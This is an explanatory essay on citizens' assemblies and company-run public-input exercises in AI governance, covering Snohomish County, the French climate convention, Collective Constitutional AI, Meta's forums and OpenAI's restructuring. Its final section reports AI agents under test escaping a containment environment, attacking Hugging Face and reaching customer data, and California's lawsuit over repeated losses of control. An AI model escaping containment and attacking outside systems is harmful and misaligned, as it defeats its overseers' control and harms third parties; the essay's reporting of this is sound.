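Members presented their report to the council in July, and the council formally recognised their work, according to Richmond (2026) in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*. This recognition does not commit the council to any action. HeraldNet's editorial had described a stronger promise, that the council would hold public hearings and then state which proposals it would and would not carry out, and why.

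Mead told Sanford that he and his colleagues probably could not adopt everything, but that he would be disappointed if they just filed the proposals away. In November he and Nehring were due to speak at a New America event on the lessons of the assembly. The event's announcement still described the 35 proposals as recommendations and mentioned no law resulting from them.

If the council does act, it will affect AI companies mostly through purchasing. If it adopts the recommendation on audits, the county would have to write into its contracts a right to see each system's error rates and records, because it can't audit a system without them. A supplier that refused could lose the business. During the second weekend, one group proposed that the county stop using any system whose audit showed an error rate above 15 per cent, and others wanted a limit closer to 5 per cent. Either limit would have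 given suppliers a clear standard and a definite penalty for missing it.

Supervisors in Los Angeles County, the most populous county in the United States, approved an AI policy in November without convening a citizens' assembly. The policy covers systems the county buys from vendors or uses through other companies' platforms, as well as those it develops itself, according to MyNewsLA's *LA County Supervisors Approve AI Policy* (2026).

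A county can use its purchasing power to demand records about the software its own staff use, but it can't tell a provider how to train a frontier model, and a large provider might rather lose one county's contract than change a product for everyone. Providers would find it harder to refuse several counties that demanded the same contract terms. Youngblood hopes other places will use the Snohomish recommendations as a blueprint, and this added bargaining power may be the best reason to do so.

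### Belgium, South Korea and Edinburgh

Belgium had held a national assembly on AI two years earlier, though Youngblood was not aware of any previous civic assembly on the subject. About 60 residents, also chosen by lottery, met over three weekends between February and April 2024 to discuss how the European Union should deal with AI. Belgium held the rotating presidency of the EU Council at the time, so the panel was advising the government that chaired the meetings where ministers from the member states negotiate EU laws.

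The panel met too late to shape the EU's AI Act, the law that mattered most to AI providers. Negotiators had settled its main terms in December 2023, before the panel's first meeting. The panel could still inform the next round of European policy, but the presidency it advised has limited power. It lasts only six months, gives the country that holds it no extra vote and does not allow that country to propose legislation. Snohomish's members had a much smaller question, and the people they advised could act on nearly all of their answers.

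South Korea's first national Climate Citizens' Assembly could affect data centre operators more directly. According to Korea Climate Assembly Wiki's *About*, the assembly began on 16 May 2026 with 200 members, 20 of whom plan the work while the other 180 only deliberate. One of the assembly's moderators runs the wiki privately, so it is not an official government source.

AI and data centres were a candidate topic for the assembly in June, but it is uncertain whether the assembly has taken them up. Korea Climate Assembly Wiki's *AI and Data Centers*, dated 1 June, describes members as already weighing the subject but labels the agenda item "proposed". A week later, the presidential climate commission was still inviting the public to suggest topics, and members were to deliberate only after a final selection (Lee, 2026, *Presidential climate body opens public agenda submissions for Citizens'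 Climate Assembly*).

It would be a strong candidate. According to the archive, about 70 per cent of South Korea's data centres are in greater Seoul, where the grid is already short of capacity, and only four of 195 recent applications to build new ones had cleared every permit. The options listed include a legal cap on the share of data centres in the capital region and a rule that new ones run entirely on renewable power from the day they open. Both would bind operators, unlike the Snohomish recommendations.

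The Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange, held in Scotland in March 2026, was a stakeholder assembly whose members were not chosen by lottery. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, it brought together 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public for one day. They examined expert evidence in a structured discussion.

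Its report recommends that the UK government set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society. It also suggests that every new commercial data centre in Scotland establish a community benefit trust, so that host communities get a tangible return. Such a trust could be worth a good deal to a town, but it would not by itself oblige the operator to explain its actions.

The report also calls for long-term funding to match the status of the national supercomputer. The University of Edinburgh hosts the supercomputer, and it also organised and published the exercise. The funding may well be a good idea, but randomly chosen residents would have had less reason to request it, which shows why the choice of participants matters.

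### What became of 149 proposals in France

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate is the best-known example of how a government handles an assembly's proposals. President Emmanuel Macron convened it after the "yellow vest" protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people chosen by lottery considered how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Macron promised that he would, "without filter", put their proposals to parliament or a referendum, or enact them directly as regulations.

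The members produced 149 proposals. Macron rejected three almost immediately: a 4 per cent levy on large companies' dividends, a motorway speed limit of 110 kilometres an hour, and a change to the preamble of the constitution. The other 146 went to ministries and parliament, where officials, lobbyists and legislators altered many of them. A separate plan for a referendum on adding the environment to the first article of the constitution failed in 2021, when the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording.

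The government said it had carried out around 100 of the assembly's proposals, in whole or in part. The environmental news site Reporterre found in 2021 that only about a tenth had survived unchanged. The members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its treatment of their work.

The proposal on domestic flights shows how both counts can be defensible. The convention wanted to end flights on routes where a train could make the journey in under four hours. The law that parliament passed in 2021 reduced this to two and a half hours, with exceptions for connecting passengers, and ended three routes from Paris's Orly airport. A minister can count the proposal as carried out because France did ban some short flights, but most of the flights the convention wanted to stop still operate, so one of its members can count it as refused. Any tally of recommendations has this problem, so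 a fair one should record the original text, the final text and the difference in effect.

Macron's promise may have made the disappointment worse. A president can't guarantee that parliament will pass a text unaltered, and members who had given up seven weekends believed him. Snohomish's council promised much less, and it will be easier to judge whether the council kept its promise.

### How often governments follow through

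The wider record looks better than the French case, although the evidence is weak. *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (OECD, 2020) covers 289 deliberative processes but has information on implementation for only 55. In about three quarters of those, the authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations, and in 11 per cent they carried out none. Authorities that acted on an assembly's advice have more reason to keep records than those that did not, so the other 234 cases probably include a higher share of failures. Counting recommendations also gives a notice on a website the same weight as a new law.

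*Cherry-Picking Participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) tracked what happened to 571 proposals from local participation exercises in Spain, most of which did not use a lottery. Officials were less likely to carry out a proposal if it was expensive or challenged what they were already doing. If the same holds in Snohomish County, the banner that tells residents they are talking to a machine has a good chance of being carried out, and the oversight board, which would cost money and question staff, has a poor one. Proposals that restrict companies face a further obstacle, because the companies can lobby between the assembly's vote and the legislature's.

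A public vote can bypass some of that filtering. In Fort Collins, Colorado, voters approved recommendations from a randomly selected assembly, which Lukensmeyer (2026) describes as a first in American history. In Ireland, voters removed the constitutional ban on abortion in a national referendum in 2018, after a citizens' assembly recommended liberalising the law.

A citizens' assembly followed by a town-wide vote would suit data centres. Residents chosen by lottery could question the developer, compare the noise studies and the tax deal, and draft conditions for the whole town to accept or reject. A well-funded company could still campaign against those conditions, as it would against any other ballot measure.

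### Permanent assemblies

Most assemblies disband after reporting, so nobody with the members' knowledge has the job of checking what happens next. Supporters of permanent assemblies regard this as the main defect of one-off assemblies. They have an additional argument when the subject is AI, because recommendations may be out of date within a year.

The German-speaking community of Belgium, a region of about 80,000 people, has had a permanent system of citizens' assemblies since 2019. A citizens' council of 24 people who have served in earlier assemblies chooses subjects and calls a new assembly by lottery for each. The regional parliament must discuss the recommendations with the assembly's members and give reasons for any that it rejects. The council then monitors what the parliament and ministers do.

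South Korea's climate assembly is also meant to be permanent. According to *South Korea to establish 'Climate Citizens' Assembly' under national climate body* (Lee, 2026), a draft decree would require government agencies to state within three months whether they have reflected the assembly's recommendations in policy. The recommendations remain advisory, but an agency that rejected one would have to say so publicly by the deadline. It is less clear who would check the agencies' answers. *Implementation Monitoring* (Korea Climate Assembly Wiki, 2026) raises the possibility of a monitoring body that could force the next assembly to reconsider a recommendation the government has not carried out.

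Snohomish's proposed oversight board is a smaller version of the same idea. Mhindra Lukka, a member of the assembly, told KNKX that the board should sort the county's systems by risk and decide how to audit them. Unlike the assembly, the board would still exist when a supplier changed its product. County employees on the board would be reviewing their own employer's decisions, so the outside experts and residents would need enough seats to outvote them.

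Critics of permanent assemblies object that voters cannot remove a bad assembly as they can a bad council. This objection is much stronger against an assembly that makes law than against one that can only demand answers. The permanent staff, who brief each new group and choose its speakers, may also gain more influence than the members. Short terms increase this risk because new members depend on the staff, but long terms turn ordinary residents into a kind of politician.

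A permanent assembly on AI could in principle question the same providers and operators every year and compare their answers. But the firms could decline its invitations unless a legislature gave it the power to summon witnesses. That power would give the assembly more influence over companies than permanence would, but legislatures have usually kept it for themselves.

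## Public input exercises run by AI companies

Some AI companies have consulted the public on their own initiative, on questions they chose themselves. In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a model, and in December 2025 it interviewed nearly 81,000 of its users. OpenAI funded experiments in public input from 2023 and later surveyed people on how its models should answer. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has held online deliberations with Stanford University since 2022. The companies have had time to act on the results of the exercises that began in 2022 and 2023.

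### How 1,002 Americans wrote principles for a model

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly through Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges possible answers using a constitution, a set of principles written by developers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, tested whether the public could supply those principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* and believe it produced the first language model trained on principles that members of the public had written together.

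The organisers chose the question of how an AI chatbot should behave. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the American population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers excluded people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter made the statements easier to use, but it removed people who do not follow AI and may still be affected by it.

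The votes became a trained model in five steps:

1. **Voting.** Participants used Polis, the website that the organisers in the Southern Highlands also chose. It opened with 21 sample statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
2. **Moderation.** The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful statements, along with demands that a constitution could not meet, such as that the AI should report illegal activity. This left 275 statements.
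3. **Selection.** Polis found two clusters of voters. The organisers took the statements with the highest scores for agreement across both until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest score to qualify was 0.723.
4. **Rewriting.** They merged similar statements and turned each into an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
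5. **Training.** A model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle. Those choices then served as the reward in a further round of training, which made answers of the preferred kind more likely.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the process as more democratic but describes it as a kind of majority rule. The selection step required more than a majority. A statement backed by 95 per cent of the larger cluster and 70 per cent of the smaller would score 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665 and fail, although about 86 per cent of all participants would have agreed with it. The smaller cluster could therefore block a principle but could not get one adopted against the larger cluster's wishes. In practice there was little to block, because on a typical statement the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was about 75 percentage points.

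### What the public's principles changed

To measure the effect, the researchers trained a second model in the same way but with Anthropic's constitution. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and its principles more often described behaviour to adopt than behaviour to avoid.

| Measure | Model with the public's constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
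|---|---|---|
| Test of general knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo points) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo points) | 0 | 22 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher |

Elo points come from chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. A gap of 22 points means raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution in about 53 of 100 comparisons. The paper's abstract describes the two models as equivalent on this measure, but the difference was just large enough to be statistically significant. So the public's constitution reduced bias but may have made the model slightly less harmless.

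The model with the public's constitution was also more willing to answer factual questions whose answers some people dispute. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific evidence, while the other model refused to answer. But it declined questions about political opinions more often than the other model, and its answers to them were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans in every political group.

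These comparisons show that the choice of constitution affects a model, but Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how faithfully the model follows it. Participants also never discussed what the model should do when two principles conflict, which left some of the hardest decisions to the model.

Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution for its products. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company used one clause from the exercise to train a model it released.

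### OpenAI's grants and survey

OpenAI's programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, began in 2023 by inviting outside teams to design ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams applied and ten received funding, according to *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* by Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who designs citizens' assemblies and advised the programme. The teams' approaches ranged from deliberative polling to community "red teaming", in which people try to provoke a model into bad behaviour. They produced prototypes, which OpenAI had not promised to use. Landemore concludes that the programme never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

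OpenAI then began to ask people about its own rules in the Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. In February 2025 it reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and in August it published the results of a survey of a similar size in *Collective alignment* (2025).

Participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all could read English. Each looked at five to 20 prompts OpenAI had selected, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. They did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the Spec. The people and the model agreed about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

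The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it looks. OpenAI admits that the model may have agreed with people partly because its earlier training included data on human preferences, rather than because of what the Spec said. The result also depends on the prompts, which nobody outside the company chose.

Where the rankings differed, researchers and an AI system proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. It published its decisions and reasons, so participants learned more about what happened to their views than many members of citizens' assemblies do. But OpenAI never asked them whether the proposals reflected what they meant. It also warned that it would be less likely to accept changes to the Spec's highest-ranking rules, so the public has most influence over the defaults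 that the company considers least important.

OpenAI defended the internal review by pointing out that participants had judged answers one at a time. Someone might reasonably prefer a chatbot that writes a persuasive political message on request, without considering the effect of millions of people requesting one. This is a good reason not to treat the rankings as votes. However, OpenAI could have asked participants to consider the wider effects, and it acknowledges that people would need more context and time to deliberate.

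In March 2026 OpenAI still described collective alignment as one of the ways it was investing in public feedback. On 29 October it reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations that their instructions do not cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct the models.

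There is no sign that OpenAI consulted the public about the five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice, so some of the changes from the 2025 survey may still be in the text.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta's exercises gave people more time to think. In the first, in 2022, nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss bullying in the company's virtual-reality products, as Landemore recounts. Meta then ran two forums on generative AI, the first over a weekend in October 2023.

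*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in Meta's 2023 forum. Meta chose the countries. Participants discussed which principles should guide how chatbots deal with users, and considered 38 proposals with arguments for and against each. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials. Stanford's software moderated the small groups on video, managing the queue of speakers and prompting people who had not spoken. Each group then agreed on questions for a panel of experts with differing views.

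This method is called deliberative polling. Participants answer the same survey before and after the discussion, as does a control group that does not deliberate. The effect of deliberation is the change among participants minus the change in the control group. If support for a proposal rose by ten points among participants and three points in the control group, the effect would be seven points. The table shows the participants' changes without subtracting those in the control group.

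| Share who agreed, before → after | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
| They should use them if the user is informed and can see and delete them | 77% → 83% | 78% → 81% | 75% → 88% | 67% → 78% |
| A chatbot should say that it is a bot in every reply | 28% → 27% | 20% → 12% | 22% → 6% | 34% → 19% |
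| AI has a positive impact | 78% → 82% | 56% → 61% | 66% → 75% | 50% → 54% |

During the discussion, people became more protective of their data but less keen to have constant reminders that they were talking to a machine. Many moved towards periodic reminders or a single notice at registration. These answers are useful to a company that designs chatbots, and a poll taken before the discussion would have produced different ones.

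The last row of the table shows that people became more favourable to AI after a weekend organised with an AI company. That might arouse suspicion, but participants also became more aware of AI's faults, which would be an odd result if the event were simply advertising. The share who agreed that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States.

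The polling company YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 people to find these participants, and fewer than one in ten took part. The researchers weighted the results by traits such as age, gender and education, and concluded that the results apply to each country's general population. But the weights, like the quotas in Snohomish County, could not correct for any unusual interest in AI among the people who took part.

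Meta's second forum on generative AI, held in October 2024, covered AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Nearly 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). Meta has continued the series. In a June 2026 report, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) describes how 319 Americans deliberated on AI wearables, including what role government and companies should have.

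It is much harder to trace what Meta changed. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024), one of Meta's governance directors, writes that the company published the results so that other firms, researchers and governments could use them. Broxmeyer also promises a further forum, which Meta later held. A speaker on the company's side told Democracy Technologies that Meta was still working out how to bring such input into its system, but that "the commitment is very real". A list of product decisions that followed from the forums would be better evidence.

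### Anthropic's interviews and its new constitution

In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that asks a fixed list of questions and adapts its follow-ups to the answers. Within a week 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Claude then sorted the answers into categories.

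The largest group of interviewees, 19 per cent, most wanted AI to help them do better work. Many others first talked about productivity but, when the interviewer asked what it would allow them to do, talked about time with their families. The most common concern was unreliability (27 per cent), followed by jobs and the economy (22 per cent) and loss of human autonomy (22 per cent). Two thirds viewed AI positively overall.

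All the participants used Claude, so the results describe customers rather than the public. Anthropic asked about their hopes before their fears, which it says may have led them to dwell on the positive. Participants did not hear each other's answers or vote on anything, so they had no way to settle disagreements. For example, about 12 per cent worried that AI was too restricted, and 11 per cent that it was too permissive or agreeable. Anthropic can therefore cite users' worries to support either loosening or tightening Claude's rules.

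Anthropic writes that the interviews inform how it builds Claude and confirmed the importance of work already under way. It also announced a follow-up study of Claude's effects on people's wellbeing, but did not name any change to a model.

On 21 January 2026, between the interviews and the publication of their results, Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists as its authors a handful of named people, several Claude models and many other contributors, and thanks Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that the outsiders included experts in law, psychology and philosophy. Landemore describes the writers as a small internal team and complains that the people who use Claude had no part in the work. On this account, the public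 had less influence on the constitution Anthropic uses than on the experimental one of 2023.

Anthropic could reply that the new document is a long explanation of its intentions, which is harder to assemble from votes than a list of one-line instructions. That would explain why it did not use Polis again, but not why it held no public deliberation on a draft. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar argues that if Anthropic thinks the text is inaccessible to the public, it should have produced a version that people could follow.

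### Measuring how much power a company gives up

Companies describe different arrangements as public input, so Ovadya and colleagues proposed a scale called the Democracy Levels. It is modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars and grades how far an organisation has handed a particular decision to a democratic process.

| Level | What the public process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; the company decides alone |
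| L1 | Informs the company, which chooses when to hold the process, what to ask and how to interpret the result |
| L2 | Produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria set in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision that the company cannot veto, provided that it is feasible |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically under agreed conditions, such as plans to deploy a new model |
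| L5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes |

The paper places Meta's Community Forums at L1, because they only inform the company's policies and products, and says that Collective Constitutional AI arguably reached L1 too. OpenAI's survey also fits L1, since OpenAI could reject any proposal in its internal review. The earlier grants belong at L0 because they gave the public no role in a decision about OpenAI's models.

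Anthropic's interviews are harder to place on the scale. They informed the company, as L1 requires, but the scale counts a process as democratic only if participants have some kind of equality at an essential stage of decision-making. The interviews had no such stage, which suggests L0. The January 2026 constitution also belongs at L0, because Anthropic and its chosen advisers wrote it.

An exercise can move up a level without a new institution. Anthropic could have brought its 2023 experiment to L2 by setting rules in advance for merging, rewriting and rejecting the public's statements. A binding promise to adopt the result would have made it L3.

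Meta has already accepted a much higher level in content moderation, where the Oversight Board it set up, a body of outside experts, makes binding decisions on whether individual posts stay on its platforms. Ovadya and colleagues grade this as L4. The board's wider advice on policy is only L1, and Meta did not design the board to represent the public. Still, the board shows that a large technology company can choose to bind itself to outsiders' decisions.

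A higher level is not always better. If participants are unrepresentative or poorly informed, a binding process commits the company to a bad decision. The paper therefore pairs the levels with questions about the quality of the process, the company's ability to bind itself and the public's trust. The subject also matters, since most people would value a veto over the release of a dangerous model more than full control over how often a chatbot says it is a machine.

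### Legitimacy without loss of control

DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* reports a speech at a conference in Brussels by Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, who argued for assemblies on data centres. She said that companies set the agenda for their exercises and keep important questions off it, that the results do not bind them, and that the processes fall short of democratic standards, for instance by excluding people who know little about AI. She asked whether a process that a company commissions can ever provide oversight of that company, or whether it is a sophisticated way of seeking legitimacy.

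The record supports her first two criticisms. The companies asked about chatbots' manners, memory, sources and personality. The answers can teach a company a lot and help it improve its products, but the exercises gave the public no power to stop anything, or to decide whether to release a model, how quickly to develop the next one, or how much to spend on data centres. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, likens OpenAI's grants to market research and notes that OpenAI made its release decisions separately, giving the company's $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense as an example.

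The institute also doubts the quality of the input. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI proposed statements such as "AI should be more convenient", and the institute takes this as a sign that the organisers had not explained the task or the limits of language models. The criticism is fair, because participants voted without discussing the subject first. It applies less to Meta's forums, which included briefings and expert panels.

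Supporters of company-run processes reply that governments alone are not enough. Ovadya and colleagues argue that AI companies have more of the relevant information, can act faster than legislatures and operate across borders, while some governments are themselves undemocratic. They regard the early exercises as imperfect but useful practice, and would rather judge them against what companies did before than against an ideal. Chwalisz similarly calls them building blocks. These are good reasons for companies to experiment, but not for them to keep the power to ignore the result, since an L2 process would be just as fast and draw on the same information.

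The argument that the exercises are early steps was also more convincing in 2023. Three years later, none of them has clearly passed L1, and two of the companies have rewritten the main documents that govern their models without a comparable public process. The companies could have moved up the scale, since they needed nobody's permission to make a binding promise.

Elected governments also ignore public advice, as happened with the French climate convention, but voters can remove them. Participants in a company's forum have no power over its managers. Accountability, as Bovens defines it, also requires an actor to explain its conduct to a forum. Meta's participants questioned experts about AI, which is useful for forming an opinion, but the company hosted the exercises and its managers did not have to answer for their conduct.

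Anthropic's own polling suggests that Americans want something firmer than public input exercises. In late 2025, Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 people from the general population, not just its users. It concluded that AI companies alone should not set the technology's direction. Only 15 per cent of respondents trusted those companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. When asked what would best ensure that AI serves humanity, 47 per cent put legal liability for harm among their top three choices, and 29 per cent chose independent watchdogs with real power.

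## Attorneys general, OpenAI and proposals for public stakes

Many of those Americans wanted legal liability, which requires someone to bring a case, often a state attorney general. Voters elect the attorney general in most states, including California and Delaware. In 2025 the attorneys general of those two states also influenced OpenAI in a rarer way, by negotiating conditions on how it could reorganise itself. California sued the company a year later.

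### Why two state officials had a say

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity incorporated in Delaware. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the charity created a for-profit subsidiary, which it controlled, to raise money for computing power.

A charity has no shareholders who could sue its directors for misusing its assets, and its beneficiaries are usually too scattered to do so. State law therefore gives the job to the attorney general. In Delaware, a state of about a million people, voters had elected Kathy Jennings to that office. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

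California's authority comes from a statute on charitable assets. The statute also covers charities from other states that do business in California, and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. Google, Meta and Anthropic did not begin as charities, so no attorney general could have used the same power over them.

Members of the public could only ask these officials to act. In 2024 the consumer group Public Citizen twice urged Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to examine OpenAI's nonprofit status, according to its *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*.

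### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI first proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the charity would no longer oversee. Directors of this kind of for-profit company must weigh shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. Investors wanted ordinary shares because the old structure capped their profits. SoftBank could cut a $40 billion investment round to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of 2025.

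Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. In May 2025, after she and Bonta pressed the company, OpenAI agreed to leave the charity in control of the new corporation. Negotiations over the details lasted until late October, when Jennings issued a "statement of no objection" and Bonta signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025).

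| Subject | Delaware's conditions | California's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The charity alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | The same, as long as the charity holds a special class of shares, Class N |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | The same |
| Safety and Security Committee | Stays in the charity and can halt the release of a model | The same, plus a contract that gives it a right of approval over the company's actions on safety |
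| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two of the charity's directors do not sit on the company's board | The same |
| Notice | Advance notice of significant changes in governance | 21 days' notice before the charity consents to a change of control, mission or Class N rights, or to moving a headquarters out of California |
| Reporting | None listed | Quarterly meetings with the company, twice-yearly meetings with the charity, and a public report each year |

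Some of California's conditions have little to do with charitable assets. During the review, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about its products' effects on children, after parents had blamed the company for their son's suicide (The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*). The memorandum includes a promise to keep reducing risks to teenagers.

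### What the states can enforce

California's memorandum is a contract that neither party can end alone, and disputes over it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. It lists no penalties, so if OpenAI broke a condition, Bonta would have to ask a judge to order compliance. A judge can easily tell whether OpenAI gave 21 days' notice or held its quarterly meetings. The promise about teenagers would be much harder to enforce, because almost any measure would satisfy it.

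If the charity planned to give up control of the company, the notice would give Bonta three weeks to study the plan, with experts at the charity's expense. He could not veto the plan himself and would then have to persuade a court to stop it. The charity's own board decides whether to give up the Class N shares, and doing so would end the charity's guaranteed control of the company.

Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information. If it had not, he could argue that he was free to object. But by then investors would have bought shares in the new company, and a court would be reluctant to take it apart.

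The charity's control also depends on directors who may have divided loyalties. All but two of them may also sit on the company's board, in which case they supervise themselves. The memorandum's remedy is annual training on their duties to the mission, which the company's chief compliance officer helps to provide.

### What critics say the public lost

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that one critic, Weissman, calls the charity's control "illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. The charity's board did try once, in November 2023, when it dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. The episode supports Weissman's conclusion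 better than his reason for it, because the board had the legal power to overrule the business but could not make its decision last.

A coalition of civic groups objected to the loss of charitable money. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, a member of the coalition urged Bonta to stop OpenAI from enriching investors with more than $300 billion meant for charity. Investors valued all of OpenAI at about that much in spring 2025, so the figure doesn't subtract whatever the charity owed them. In the restructuring, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion.

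In April 2025, when OpenAI still planned to end the charity's control, former OpenAI employees and others signed *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter asking both attorneys general to stop the plan. The letter warned that the plan would also remove the cap on investors' profits. The officials preserved the charity's control, at least formally, but the cap was removed.

Under the old terms, the earliest investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and the charity would get everything above the caps. Suppose, to simplify, that all the investors together could take the first $1 trillion.

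| Total the company eventually pays out | Charity's share under the cap | Charity's share with a 26 per cent stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The restructuring leaves the OpenAI foundation better off if OpenAI becomes a very successful ordinary company, but worse off if AI makes OpenAI richer than any company in history. OpenAI had adopted its cap on investors' profits with the second possibility in mind, so critics were right to treat the loss as serious, even though the foundation's $130 billion stake makes it one of the world's largest charities.

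Neither official set any condition on how much compute OpenAI could build or rent. Fortune (2025) reported that, as part of the same reorganisation, OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. People who live near the data centres this money pays for had no part in the negotiations.

### California's lawsuit

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a research environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they reached five customer datasets. Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena (a legal demand for information) on the 30th and sued on 16 November (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). The defendants are the company and the charity, which he had fought to keep in control of it.

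Bonta makes two legal claims in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but Bonta alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack.

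This claim could give legal force to safety promises that OpenAI made voluntarily. If the state wins, companies that publicly describe their safeguards would need to be able to show that they used them, though they may respond by describing less.

The other claim is public nuisance, which means interference with rights that a whole community shares. Californian cities and counties used it against makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million, 19 years after the case began. Lead paint was already in people's homes, whereas Bonta has to persuade a court that OpenAI's tests are a continuing danger to people whose computers no agent has touched. His best evidence is probably the company's admission to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua.

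The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants the company to return money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the violations, and pay penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

The size of the penalties depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted once against each of the two named defendants, they would owe 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But Californian courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 an appeals court used this method to uphold $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. OpenAI's statements to millions of users could therefore cost it far more than the incidents.

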